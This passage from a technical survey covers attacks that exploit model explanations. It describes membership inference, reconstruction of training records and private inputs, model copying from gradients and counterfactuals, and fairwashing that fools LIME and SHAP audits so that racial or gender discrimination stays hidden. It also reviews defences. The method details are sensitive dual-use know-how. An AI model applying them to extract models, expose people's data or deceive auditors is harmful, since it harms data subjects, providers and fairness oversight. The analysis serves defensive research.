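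Oksuz and colleagues report the figure of 5.13% at 1% for the refined version, using the home-equity data and a counterfactual method that relies on a neural network to keep its outputs realistic. In the same setting, the attack ranked a random member above a random non-member 68% of the time. In several settings with census and diabetes data, it performed close to chance. Offering counterfactuals therefore doesn't by itself expose training records, and a provider would have to test its own combination of data, model and counterfactual method to know whether its records are at risk.

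Ezzeddine and co-authors found a larger effect on recordings of brain activity. According to Oksuz and colleagues, their attack was right 58% of the time without counterfactuals and 77% of the time with them. These are average accuracies, so they don't show how many people the attacker could identify with confidence.

### The fall in confidence when important features change

Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Please Tell Me More* (2024), use the explanation to choose which features of an image to disturb in further queries. They found that models rely more on an image's key features when the image was in the training data. Disturbing those features should therefore reduce the model's confidence more for training images than for other images.

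The attacker first gets an explanation that ranks the pixels of an image by importance. They replace a growing share of the most important pixels with blends of neighbouring pixels, query the model each time, and record how its confidence falls. They then repeat this starting from the least important pixels. Using a shadow model whose training images are known, the attacker trains a classifier to decide from the two confidence curves and the model's loss whether an image was in the training set. The curves can separate images that the loss cannot. Even among images with a loss below 0.01, confidence fell further for those in the training set.

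Liu and colleagues tested seven explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, on four sets of images. They also ran the attack without explanations, dividing each image into patches of similar colour and disturbing some of those instead. The table gives true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Images | Four earlier attacks, no explanations | New attack, no explanations | New attack, with explanations |
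|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 0.2–0.5% | 3.9% | 4.3–5.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 0.0–0.2% | 0.6% | 1.0–1.3% |
| CINIC-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 0.2–0.5% | 0.5% | 1.8–2.2% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.1–0.2% | 0.6% | 0.6–1.4% |

These results count against the conjecture that LIME and SmoothGrad are immune. SmoothGrad leaked the most on all four image sets. It was also the most faithful of the seven methods in a test that removed the pixels each method ranked highest. Liu and colleagues suggest that a more accurate map helps the attacker choose which pixels to disturb. If so, a provider may have to choose between privacy and faithfulness.

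### How much of the leak comes from the explanation

The main criticism that Oksuz and colleagues make of this literature is that many studies change the attack at the same time as they add the explanation. A new attack may succeed because it has a better statistical test, more queries or more data, and the explanation may contribute little. To isolate its contribution, they define marginal leakage as

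marginal leakage = M(with prediction and explanation) − M(with prediction only)

where M is the attack's success on some measure, and the attacker's background knowledge and number of queries are the same in both terms. Few studies report the second term.

Liu and colleagues compared attacks with and without explanations, and found that the benefit of explanations depended on the data. On CIFAR-100, the best earlier attack found 0.5% of members, while the new attack found 3.9% without explanations and between 4.3% and 5.2% with them, so most of the improvement came from the new attack itself. On CINIC-10, the new attack without explanations did no better than the best earlier one, and adding explanations roughly quadrupled its success. The comparison isn't perfect, because one version disturbs patches and the other disturbs single pixels, so they differ in more than the use of explanations.

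Another control gave the attacker explanations of their own shadow model instead of the target model. On CIFAR-100, the true-positive rate fell to between 2.2% and 3.7%, below the 3.9% achieved without any explanations. This attack therefore seems to work worse with poor explanations than with none. Oksuz and colleagues quote the 2.2% to 3.7% figures as representative of the attack, but the main results are those in the table.

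In an earlier test, Liu and colleagues gave an attack in the style of Shokri and colleagues both the loss and the whole explanation. It found 0.3% to 0.6% of CIFAR-100 members, while an attack that used only the model's outputs found 0.5%. Measured with that attack, the marginal leakage would have been about zero, but a low figure may mean only that nobody has yet found the right way to use the explanation.

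### DeepLeak's fifteen methods

In DeepLeak, Ben Hmida and colleagues gave the attacker only the explanation. The attacker trained a shadow model, explained its predictions for members and non-members of its training set, and trained a classifier to tell the two sets of explanations apart. The researchers ran all fifteen explanation methods on their default settings.

On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified about 1% of training-set members from Grad-CAM, 5% from SHAP, and 10% from LIME and SmoothGrad. The rate was highest, at 45%, for Anchors, which lists the feature values (here, image patches) that nearly guarantee a prediction. On traffic signs, the rate for Anchors was 81%. If these rates held for an ordinary attacker, some common explanation methods would be unsafe to offer at all.

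The higher success rates that Ben Hmida and colleagues report for their attack probably don't hold outside their set-up. When they first used the standard set-up, in which the shadow model's members and non-members come from the same source, the attack found only 0.07% to 0.52% of CIFAR-10 members across seven methods. They then made the attacker stronger by training the shadow model on part of the target's own training set and taking its non-members from a different source of images. A classifier trained this way may partly learn to recognise the source of an image. They also ran each attack with twenty random seeds and reported the best run. A defender might reasonably want to know the worst case, but the best of twenty runs overstates what an attacker can expect from one.

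In another test, the shadow model and the target model shared no training images. The attack still found 0.9% to 9% of members across the seven methods, so overlap doesn't explain most of the increase.

The ranking of methods also changes between datasets. Integrated Gradients exposed 5% of training-set members on CIFAR-10 and 44% on traffic signs, while SmoothGrad exposed 10% and 6%. Ben Hmida and colleagues trace the leaks to extreme gradient values, attributions concentrated on a few features, and explanations that change a lot when the input changes slightly, all of which occur across methods. Oksuz and colleagues likewise conclude that no family of explanations is always unsafe, and that such properties predict leakage better than which method is used.

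### Explanations that display training records

Some explanations include actual training records. To find the training records that most influenced a prediction, one method estimates how the model's loss on that prediction would change if each record were absent from training. It then shows those records to the user as examples.

A training record usually has a strong influence on the model's prediction for it, so an attacker can submit a record and check whether the explanation returns that same record as an example. If it does, the record was certainly in the training data. Shokri and colleagues found that when the provider shows five examples, an attacker can identify, on average, at least a quarter of the records in each of three datasets this way. They also found signs that outliers and some minority groups are at higher risk, because unusual records have more influence.

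The attacker can also rebuild the dataset without starting with any records. Random queries recover few records, because the explanations keep returning the same very influential ones, which are often mislabelled. Shokri and colleagues designed an algorithm that constructs each new query so that the records already found have no influence on it, and the explanation must therefore show a new one. For a classifier of dog and fish photographs with 2,048 features, the algorithm recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 training records.

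The number of features limits how many records this algorithm can recover. On census and hospital data, each with 2,000 records and a little over 100 features, it recovered only about 92 and 81 records. A simpler method, which submits each recovered record as the next query, can do better on these datasets. It typically recovers slightly more records than the largest group of records that lead to one another, which averaged 167 records in the census data and 228 in the hospital data.

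Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026), in *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, tested seven explanation methods whose output includes values from the training data. Using census and heart-disease records, they found that all seven allow membership inference and four let an attacker extract complete training records. Three of those four do so because they show real records as examples. One of these three is DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, when the user sets it to pick them from the training data.

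The fourth is the individual conditional expectation plot, which doesn't appear to contain any records. It has one line for each training record, showing how the model's prediction for that record would change if one feature took other values. Suppose the bank with the score x1 times x2 publishes such plots, and its training records contain the values 1, 2 and 4 for x1 and the values 1 and 3 for x2. One record's line passes through the scores 1, 2 and 4 in the x1 plot, and through 2 and 6 in the x2 plot. The record's true score must lie on both lines, so it is 2, the only score they share. The first line reaches 2 at x1 = 2 and the second at x2 = 1, so the record is (2, 1). The attacker must be able to match each record's lines across plots, and the attack fails if the two lines share more than one score.

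A provider can prevent the most direct of these leaks by not showing real records. For example, the search that Wachter and colleagues proposed constructs new points to use as counterfactuals, though these may describe combinations of features that no real person has.

### Recovering the input behind an explanation

An explanation can also expose someone who was never in the training data, because the provider computes it from that person's own record. A linear model is the simplest case. The formula for additive models in the previous section then gives a feature with weight w the Shapley value

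φ = w (x − mean)

where x is the person's value and the mean is taken over the reference population. Suppose that w is 0.5, the mean is 40 and a person's explanation gives the feature a value of 5. Then x − 40 = 5/0.5 = 10, so x = 50.

An attacker who doesn't know the weight or the mean can find both with two queries. If an input of 60 gets a Shapley value of 10 and an input of 80 gets 20, the value rises by 0.5 per unit, which is the weight, and reaches zero at 40, which is the mean. Toma and Kikuchi, whose results Oksuz and colleagues summarise, showed that an attacker can recover inputs to a linear regression exactly from exact Shapley values. In Toma and Kikuchi's experiments on census, bank-marketing and credit-card data, the risk for other models varied with the model and the search algorithm.

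Curved models can leave the attacker unsure of a feature's value. Bank B's score in the previous section rises with x1 and then falls, so an attribution of 2 means that x1 is either 2 or 2/3. Interactions between features create more uncertainty.

Luo and co-authors tested whether the attack still works despite these complications on explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker submits their own inputs, collects the Shapley values and learns a mapping from explanations back to inputs. They then apply the mapping to another customer's explanation. Oksuz and colleagues report that the attack worked to varying degrees on neural networks, support vector machines, random forests and boosted trees, with neural networks generally the most vulnerable. Luo and co-authors also tested the attack with an attacker who had no sample of similar data.

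The features that mattered most to the model, which are the ones an explanation is meant to report, were the easiest to recover. In the linear formula, this is because an error e in the Shapley value puts the recovered input off by e/w, where w is the feature's weight, so the same error matters less when the weight is large. A feature with zero weight always has a Shapley value of zero, which reveals nothing about the input's value.

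An explanation can reveal a person's private data when someone else obtains it, for example from breached storage, by intercepting it, or because the person posted it on social media. Zhao and co-authors assume these routes. They trained a network to reconstruct an image from the model's prediction and a saliency map, and the map improved the result over using the prediction alone. A saliency map has the same layout as the image, so it preserves some of the image's shapes. Using maps for several classes at once improved the reconstruction further.

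Withholding explanations did not fully solve this problem. Zhao and co-authors trained a substitute that produced explanations for a model that released none, and these explanations also improved the reconstruction.

An attacker may want only one hidden fact about a person, such as their race or sex. Duddu and Boutet trained classifiers to infer these attributes from explanations, using four datasets and four kinds of model. They tested models that took race and sex as inputs and models whose training and input data left them out. In both cases, the classifiers inferred race and sex better from explanations than from predictions, and combining the two didn't consistently help.

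The second version matters for a bank that removes sex from its model to treat men and women alike. If work history differs between the sexes, its attributions will too, and a reader of the explanation may be able to infer a person's sex. But work history would let an attacker guess a person's sex even without the model. If the attacker could have known the proxy features anyway, the attack should therefore be compared with a guess from those features alone.

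### Protecting training records

The strongest protection for training records is differential privacy, which a provider can obtain by limiting each record's effect on training and adding random noise. Take any two training sets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible models. Training is differentially private if

P(model from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(model from D′ is in S) + δ

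Smaller values of ε give stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure.

The definition limits membership inference directly. Let S contain every model that would lead the attacker to flag the record. If D contains the record and D′ does not, the two probabilities are the attack's true-positive and false-positive rates. Hence

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Differential privacy with ε = 1 and negligible δ limits any attack to a true-positive rate of 2.7% at a false-positive rate of 1%, so the counterfactual attack could not reach its 5.13% under this guarantee.

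The same limit covers explanations because, as Patel and co-authors point out, an explanation computed only from a private model cannot weaken the guarantee. Theorists call this the post-processing property, and it applies to every explanation method and every attack, including future ones. Any set of explanations that would lead the attacker to flag the record corresponds to the set of models that produce them, and the inequality already holds for every set of models.

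The condition is that the explanation does not use the training data again. SHAP violates this condition if its reference population consists of training records, and so does any method that shows influential examples. Patel and co-authors therefore designed separate protection for the data that an explanation method uses. The results of Ben Hmida and colleagues fit this distinction. On CIFAR-10, private training with ε = 8 cut the attack rate from 10.3% to 0% for LIME, but only from 14.9% to 13.8% for ProtoDash, which explains a prediction by showing representative examples from a dataset.

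Private training also did little to protect Anchors explanations. The attack's success rate fell from 45% to 42% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 43% to 62% on CIFAR-100. The theorem allows this because e^ε is almost 3,000 when ε = 8, so the limit at 0.1% false positives is above 100% and guarantees nothing. Private training with such a large ε may work well in practice, as it did for LIME, but the evidence for that is experimental.

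Researchers disagree about how much differential privacy degrades a model and its explanations. When Liu and colleagues trained an image classifier from scratch, even ε = 200,000 lowered its accuracy by 11 percentage points, and ε = 100 lowered it by 35. The attack's success rate fell to 0.2% and 0.1%, respectively. But at ε = 200,000, the Grad-CAM maps also identified important pixels less well than a simple edge detector that ignores the model.

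Huang and colleagues got much better results by fine-tuning pre-trained models privately, with ε between 0.5 and 8. Their strongest attack fell close to chance in almost every case, and the models kept most of their accuracy. Pre-training probably accounts for much of the difference, because the model has less left to learn from the private records. But private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data, and Huang and colleagues did not test whether the explanations were still useful.

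A provider can instead alter the explanations without changing the model. For methods without adjustable settings, DeepLeak clips extreme attributions, sets weak ones to zero and then adds noise. For other methods, it searches for safer settings, such as fewer image patches in LIME. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the share of members exposed by the attack from 10.3% to 0.12% for LIME and from 5% to 0% for SHAP. Anchors still exposed 14% of members.

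Ben Hmida and colleagues report that usefulness fell by at most 3.3% on average, but their measure of usefulness is weak. They treat an explanation as useful if it changes little when the input changes slightly. An uninformative explanation that gave every applicant the same numbers would therefore get a perfect score. Only tests of faithfulness would show whether the altered explanations still describe the model. Oksuz and colleagues add that researchers often test such defences against a fixed attacker, while a real one could request the same explanation many times and average out the noise.

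Protecting only the prediction does not stop these attacks. MemGuard, a defence that predates them, slightly changes a model's confidence scores to make membership classifiers less accurate. Liu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100 with four explanation methods. Because MemGuard leaves the explanations unchanged, their attack still identified 2.3% to 2.6% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, about half its usual success. A provider that releases both predictions and explanations has to test them together.

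### Protecting the explained person

Differentially private training does nothing for a person whose explanation has leaked, unless their record was also in the training data. The linear model in the example could be perfectly private with respect to its training records, and a Shapley value of 5 would still reveal an input of 50. (Private training doesn't keep the model itself secret either, and copying a model through its explanations is a separate kind of attack.)

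Adding noise to the explanation helps, but unevenly. In the same example, noise with a typical size of 1 would put the attacker's estimate of the input off by about 2, so they would still know that it was close to 50. For a feature with a weight of 0.05, the same noise would put the estimate off by about 20. Equal noise on every attribution therefore protects the most important features least, and enough noise to hide those would also hide the reasons for the decision. Rounding has the same drawback. Allana and Dara have tested how well noise stops attackers from inferring hidden attributes and how faithful the explanations remain. However, Oksuz and colleagues find that the field still lacks a formal definition of privacy for the explained record.

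Ordinary data security is more useful here. Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating explanation reports as sensitive personal data, with encryption, access only for staff who need it, limits on how long the provider keeps them, and a log of who has read them. Limiting queries is less effective, because an attacker with a stolen report needs only enough queries to learn how explanations relate to inputs, which takes two for a linear model. None of these measures protects a report that its owner chooses to share, so a rejected applicant who posts their Shapley values online to complain about the bank may also reveal their income.

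## Attack experiments that copy a model from its explanations

Explanations can reveal information about a model as well as about the people in its data. In model extraction, someone builds a copy of a model from its answers to queries. The copier may want to stop paying for the original, sell a rival service, or test other attacks on the copy, where no provider limits the number of queries. Most experiments measure success by agreement, the share of test inputs on which the copy and the original make the same prediction.

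An explanation helps an attacker copy a model because it contains more numbers than a prediction. If the model has d input features, a yes-or-no decision gives the attacker one bit and a score gives one number, while a gradient gives d numbers. A counterfactual also gives d numbers, which describe a point near the decision boundary that the attacker would otherwise have to search for.

### Gradients

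Suppose a bank scores applicants as 3·x1 + 4·x2. The gradient of the score is (3, 4) for every applicant, so a single gradient explanation reveals both weights. Someone copying the model from scores alone would need two queries, or 784 for a linear model with 784 features. If the bank returns a logistic regression's probability p and its gradient instead, the copier can still recover the weights by dividing the gradient by p(1 − p), the factor described in the previous section. When p is 0.6, this factor is 0.24, and dividing a gradient of (0.72, 0.96) by it gives (3, 4).

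Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this result to neural networks with one hidden layer. Such a network computes

f(x) = Σ wᵢ max(aᵢ · x, 0)

where the sum runs over h hidden units, aᵢ holds the input weights of unit i, and wᵢ is its output weight. A unit is off when aᵢ · x is negative. The gradient changes only where a unit switches on or off, and the size of the change gives that unit's weights.

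A network with two hidden units might compute the score 2·max(x1 − x2, 0) + max(x1 + x2, 0). At (2, 1) both units are on, and the gradient is (3, −1). At (1, 2) only the second is on, and the gradient is (1, 1). The difference, (2, −2), comes entirely from the first unit. The copier cannot tell from this difference whether that unit is 2·max(x1 − x2, 0) or 2·max(x2 − x1, 0), since both bend in the same place by the same amount, but can find out with a few queries for scores. In a larger network with h hidden units, the copier picks a random line through the input space and uses binary search to find the h places where the gradient changes.

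Milli and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this method recovers the network exactly using on the order of h log h queries. Without gradients, copying the network takes at least on the order of dh queries, because it has dh + h weights and each query returns only one number. The number of gradient queries does not depend on d, so explanations reduce the number of queries most when inputs have many features, as images do. The theorem assumes that the hidden units' input weights are linearly independent, which rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs, and it does not cover deeper networks.

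Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match both the predictions and the gradients of the original model. A copy of a small convolutional network for handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only predictions. For the same kind of network trained on small photographs, the numbers of queries were 100 and 10,000. Gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold for two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, and helped very little when a ResNet-18 copied a VGG11.

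The attacker did not need realistic images of digits. With random noise as input, 10 gradient queries produced a digit classifier with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 prediction queries produced one with 71% accuracy.

Noise works much less well on harder tasks, and a copier may have no suitable images to send, for example if the provider trained the original on medical scans. *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) uses gradient explanations to copy a model without such images. The copier trains a second network, the generator, to produce inputs for which the copy and the original give different outputs, and then trains the copy on the original's outputs for those inputs.

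To improve the generator, the copier has to know how the disagreement between the original and the copy changes with the input. Suppose the original outputs 5 and the copy outputs 3, so their squared disagreement is 4. If the original's slope is 2 and the copy's is 1.5, the squared disagreement grows at a rate of 2 × (5 − 3) × (2 − 1.5) = 2. The copier already knows everything in this calculation except the original's slope, which the explanation supplies. Without explanations, the copier has to estimate that slope from extra queries.

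In the published version of this experiment, according to the review by Oksuz and colleagues, the copy of a classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs reached 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries. The same kind of attack without gradients needed 20 million. This eightfold saving may be an overestimate, because the inventors of the attack without gradients had reported 88.1% accuracy after 20 million queries. MEGEX reached 90.4% after 10 million in the 2021 version, which is at least a twofold saving over that result. On photographs of house numbers, gradients made no difference to the final accuracy. Miura and colleagues also restarted the few runs in which the copy failed to learn, and a real attacker would have to pay for those queries too.

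### Counterfactuals

The bank that requires 3·x1 + 4·x2 to be at least 25 refuses an applicant at (0, 0). The nearest approved point in straight-line distance is (3, 4). The shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the direction from (0, 0) to (3, 4) gives the ratio of the weights. That ratio and the boundary point (3, 4) are enough for the copier to predict every decision the bank makes.

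The distance measure affects how much one answer reveals. If the bank adds up the changes to each feature, as Wachter and colleagues recommended, and both features vary equally among applicants, the nearest approval is (0, 6.25), which is only one point on the boundary. A second query at (1, 0) returns (1, 5.5), and the two points determine the line. For d features, the copier needs d such queries. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) works out query counts of this kind for linear classifiers, assuming the service always returns the exact closest point.

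For other models, the copier can treat each counterfactual as an extra training example. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, tested this on a neural network that used the Adult census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. With 1,000 queries and one counterfactual per query, the result depended on what the copier knew about the population:

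| Copier's knowledge | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|
| Sample of similar people | 94–95% |
| How each feature varies, but not how features go together | About 93% |
| Only the possible values | 84–86% |

A copy trained on 8,059 predictions without counterfactuals agreed with the original only 81% of the time. This copy may have learned almost nothing, because its accuracy on people's actual incomes was 76%, the same as a model would score by predicting the lower income for everyone. Comparing against it may therefore exaggerate the advantage of counterfactuals, and an agreement of 84–86% is only slightly better. The 93% agreement is still substantial, and the copier did not need to know the original's architecture to get it.

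*DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) addresses a weakness in training a copy on queries and counterfactuals together. The counterfactual lies near the true boundary, but the original query may be far from it. A copier who knows only that the bank refuses (0, 0) and approves (3, 4) will tend to put the boundary halfway between them. That copy would approve someone at (2, 3), whose score of 18 is well below the required 25.

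Wang and colleagues submit the counterfactual as a new query and ask for its own counterfactual. Suppose the service slightly overshoots the decision boundary and returns (3.3, 4.4) for the applicant at (0, 0). Submitting that point returns (2.7, 3.6), just on the other side of the boundary, and the midpoint of the two is (3, 4). Wang and colleagues prove that one such pair recovers a linear model's decisions exactly if the service overshoots by the same amount in both directions. On five datasets with neural networks as targets, two-sided queries gave the highest agreement between copy and target when the copier made few queries. The advantage shrank with more queries, because enough predictions of any kind can train a good copy.

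### Exact copies of decision trees

A decision tree classifies an input by a series of questions, such as whether income exceeds some cutoff, and a random forest combines many trees. The boundaries of both are made of straight pieces, each at a fixed value of one feature. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, use this to recover the whole decision rule:

1. Query the centre of the input space and ask for the closest counterfactual.
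2. Split the space at the value of each feature that the counterfactual changed.
3. Repeat the process inside each part.
4. When a part contains no counterfactual, give all of it the same label.

In their example, two features range from 0 to 1. The closest counterfactual to the centre, (0.5, 0.5), is (0.5, 0.4), so the copier splits the space at x2 = 0.4. A query in the upper part then reveals another split at x1 = 0.7. Once every part has a label, the copy is guaranteed to agree with the original on every possible input, unlike in an attack that only trains a copy.

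The number of queries can grow very quickly with the number of features. If the model's decisions form a chessboard with ten cutoffs on each of two features, the copier must query all 121 squares. With six features, there are about 1.8 million. Khouna and colleagues prove that no other method of repeatedly splitting the space has a better worst-case guarantee, but real trees are usually much simpler than chessboards. In tests on public datasets, their attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, an earlier exact attack that needs the service to reveal which branch of the tree each input reaches. They tested random forests only on COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records with five features.

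The attack also needs a service that finds the exact closest counterfactual within any region the copier chooses. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, point out that real services rarely offer this. But applicants could use something similar, because someone who cannot change their age or earn more than a certain amount needs counterfactuals that respect those limits.

### Why diversity helps applicants and copiers

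A counterfactual that requires a higher income does not help an applicant who cannot raise theirs. Some services therefore return several different counterfactuals for each query, which gives an attacker copying the model several points on its decision boundary at once.

The bank from the first section, which requires x1 times x2 to be at least 3, might tell the applicant at (2, 1) that either (3, 1) or (2, 1.5) would qualify. A copier could estimate the boundary by drawing a straight line through these two points. A third option, (2.4, 1.25), would show that the boundary curves, since the line passes through (2.5, 1.25). This option would give the applicant another way to qualify, but it would also improve the copier's estimate of the boundary.

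Aïvodji and colleagues found that the copy agreed more often with the original model as the number of counterfactuals per query rose from one to as many as seven. Khouna and colleagues ran the older attacks on tree-based models. Copies trained on DiCE's counterfactuals, which come from a rough search, were better than copies trained on the exact closest points, probably because DiCE's were more varied. A provider could limit the leak by returning only one counterfactual per person, but some applicants would then get advice they can't follow.

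### Attributions as a guide to the next query

Attributions can help an attacker choose which inputs to query next. *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) uses this idea to attack small models such as decision trees and logistic regressions. The attacker starts with one or a few examples of each class and requests a LIME or SHAP explanation for each example. The attacker then changes the features that the explanation ranks highest, queries the altered examples, and repeats. Finally, the attacker trains a copy on all the answers.

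LIME is especially convenient for copying a model because its standard version divides each continuous feature into ranges and reports which range the input falls in. If an explanation lists "humidity above 88.5" as a reason for a prediction, someone copying the model can try a humidity just below 88.5.

AUTOLYCUS copied a decision tree for classifying irises perfectly with 10 queries, while PathFinding needed 246. On the Adult data, AUTOLYCUS used 1,000 queries to reach 99.8% agreement with a logistic regression, but only 93.7% with a decision tree. PathFinding copied an Adult tree exactly with 18,323 queries. AUTOLYCUS failed on images because the importance of single pixels provided too little information, and it needed more varied starting examples to copy complex trees.

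These results do not show how much the explanations contributed. Magara and colleagues tested this by replacing parts of the attack across six datasets and five kinds of model. Choosing features at random worked as well as choosing those that SHAP or LIME ranked highest. LIME's range limits raised agreement by 7 percentage points on average and by up to 41 on a crop dataset. But by default these limits are the quartiles of the provider's background data and contain no information about the model. A copier who computed quartiles from their own data did as well, except when that data lacked most of the classes.

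They then built an attack that requests no explanations. Its agreement was about 7 points higher than that of AUTOLYCUS on data with continuous features and 2.5 points lower on purely categorical data. Explanations therefore seem to add almost no leakage in this kind of attack.

This does not make SHAP values safe to release, because AUTOLYCUS uses only their ranking. The values themselves reveal a linear model's weights after two well-chosen queries, as in the attack on private inputs in the previous section. Attributions can also serve as extra training targets for a copy. Oksuz and colleagues describe experiments by Yan and co-authors in which training a copy to match the explanations as well as the predictions raised its accuracy by 9.25 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but by only 1.25 on handwritten digits.

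### Defences against copying

Limiting queries works best against attacks that need millions of them, such as MEGEX, and much less well against an attack that needs 1,000. Aïvodji and colleagues note that their copier can choose all the queries in advance and spread them over many accounts, so that they look like ordinary users' queries. A strict limit would also stop legitimate investigations. Le Merrer and Trédan's investigator, for example, could need more than a thousand pairs of queries to detect the use of forbidden features.

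Another option is to add noise to the explanations. Suppose the bank with weights 3 and 4 adds noise with a typical size of 1 to each gradient. A copier who averages 100 explanations reduces the typical error to 0.1. Refusing repeated queries would not prevent this, because a linear model has the same gradient for every applicant. Averaging is harder for more complicated models, but noise has given little protection in experiments. Milli and colleagues found that SmoothGrad's averaged gradients helped the copier as much as raw gradients did. In one of the attacks by Yan and co-authors, disturbing the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Oksuz and colleagues reported that noise did not stop AUTOLYCUS, which is unsurprising if the feature rankings contribute so little.

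A provider can withhold the most useful part of an explanation. This works if the copier cannot get that part elsewhere, as with exact gradients of a large network, but it fails for LIME's range limits. Watermarks, hidden patterns that a copy inherits from the original, let a provider recognise a copy offered to the public. They don't help if a competitor uses the copy only internally.

Ezzeddine and co-authors generated the counterfactuals with differential privacy. According to the review, this lowered the copy's agreement with the original model towards the level a copier reaches without counterfactuals. Differential privacy cannot lower agreement below that level, because the copier still has the predictions. It may also make the advice worse. If noise moves the counterfactual from (3, 4) to (4, 5), the bank would still approve the applicant, but the applicant would have to raise both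 features by one unit more than necessary.

Differentially private training does nothing to keep the model secret. Suppose that private training changes the bank's weights from 3 and 4 to 3.1 and 3.9. The bank now uses the new weights to make decisions, and one gradient explanation reveals them exactly. The privacy guarantee still holds, because it limits only how much any one person's record can affect the model. It would hold even if the bank published every weight. Hiding the model in the same sense would require the bank's answers to stay almost the same whatever model it used, which would make them useless. Adding privacy noise to each answer may make it harder to copy a model from its predictions, but Milli and colleagues thought it unclear whether this would work for explanations.

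### The value of a copy

Nearly all the targets in these experiments were small research models trained on public data. The largest were image classifiers with ten classes. Commercial models may be harder to copy because they have more features and change over time. Some may be easier to copy, because many lenders still use simple scoring rules.

The experiments also provide little evidence of what a copy is worth. At a tenth of a cent per query, the 1,000 queries in the Adult experiment would cost $1, and the 2.5 million in the MEGEX experiment would cost $2,500. The copy of the Adult model was about 84% accurate, compared with 84.7% for the original. But the Adult data include people's actual incomes, so anyone could train a similar model without querying the original. A copy of a lender's model would be more valuable, because competitors do not have the lender's records of who repaid.

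Even then, 94% agreement means a different decision for 600 of every 10,000 applicants. A competitor might lose very little if these are mostly borderline cases, but if the copy wrongly approves a small group of very risky borrowers, the competitor could lose more than it saved by not building its own model. To measure the commercial damage, researchers would have to compare the profit from a copy with that from the best model the competitor could have built alone for the same money.

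## Attack experiments in which the provider fakes the explanation

In the last two sections, outsiders used explanations to learn more than the provider meant to reveal. In this section, the attacker is the provider, which wants its explanations to reveal less. In the bouncer problem, the provider did this by explaining a model it did not use. This deception fails if an auditor can run LIME or SHAP on the real model. However, researchers have built discriminatory models that pass even this check, and they have also faked explanations without changing the model.

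### Why artificial inputs are a weak point

LIME and SHAP query a model on altered copies of a person's record, and many of these copies are unrealistic. If Kernel SHAP replaces the age in a 60-year-old's record with 22 and keeps the rest, the result may be a 22-year-old with 35 years of work experience. A bank will never receive an application from such a person, but the model's output for this record still affects the explanation. A provider can therefore manipulate the explanation by changing the model's output for unrealistic records while keeping its decisions about real applicants the same.

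Gradients have the same weakness. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that scores applicants as 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The gradient, (0.9, 0.1), shows the discrimination. The bank then adds a third feature, tax paid, which is always 40% of income. It can now add 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score without changing any decision, because this term is zero for every real applicant. The gradient becomes (0.9, 400.1, −1,000), which makes gender look negligible. The 400.1 for income measures how the score would change if income rose and tax did not, which is impossible under a fixed tax rate.

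Anders and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that inputs have D features, but real data vary in only d independent directions. For any model and any target explanation, there is another model that gives the same outputs on all real data and whose gradient matches the target with a mean squared error of at most d/D, where 1 is the worst possible error. For photographs, d is probably far smaller than D, so a provider could fake almost the whole saliency map. For a loan model with seven features that vary in six directions, the limit is 6/7, so the proof guarantees almost no resemblance to the target.

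The theorem covers only gradients, gradient times input and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes credit backwards through a network. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) describe the result more broadly in their survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, as proof that no axiomatic post-hoc method can reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones.

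As a defence, Anders and colleagues keep only the part of an explanation that lies along the directions in which real data vary. In the loan example, this turns both the original gradient and the faked one into about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03), so gender stands out again. With real data, the auditor must estimate those directions from a large set of records, which usually belong to the provider.

### Hiding race from LIME and SHAP

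*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known attack. A detector classifies each input as a real record or an altered copy, then sends real records to a discriminatory model and altered copies to a harmless one. Because LIME and SHAP rely mainly on altered copies, their explanations describe the harmless model.

Slack and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets: COMPAS records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, Communities and Crime data on 1,994 American communities, and the German Credit data. The discriminatory model used only the sensitive feature, which was race in COMPAS, the white share of the population in Communities and Crime, and gender in German Credit. The harmless model used one or two invented decoy features unrelated to race in the first two datasets, and its decoy in German Credit was the size of loan payments relative to income.

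Without the attack, the explanations ranked the sensitive feature as most important. The table shows how often the attack removed it from first place on records held back from training. The last column shows how often the classifier built to fool SHAP still made the same decision as the discriminatory model.

| Dataset | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Same decisions (SHAP attack) |
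|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested | 80% |

The LIME attack is the stronger result because it reproduced the discriminatory model's decisions every time. For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, while its coefficient for the decoy feature went from 0 to 0.42. The SHAP attack changed up to a quarter of the decisions, so a provider using it would give up some of the discrimination it was trying to hide.

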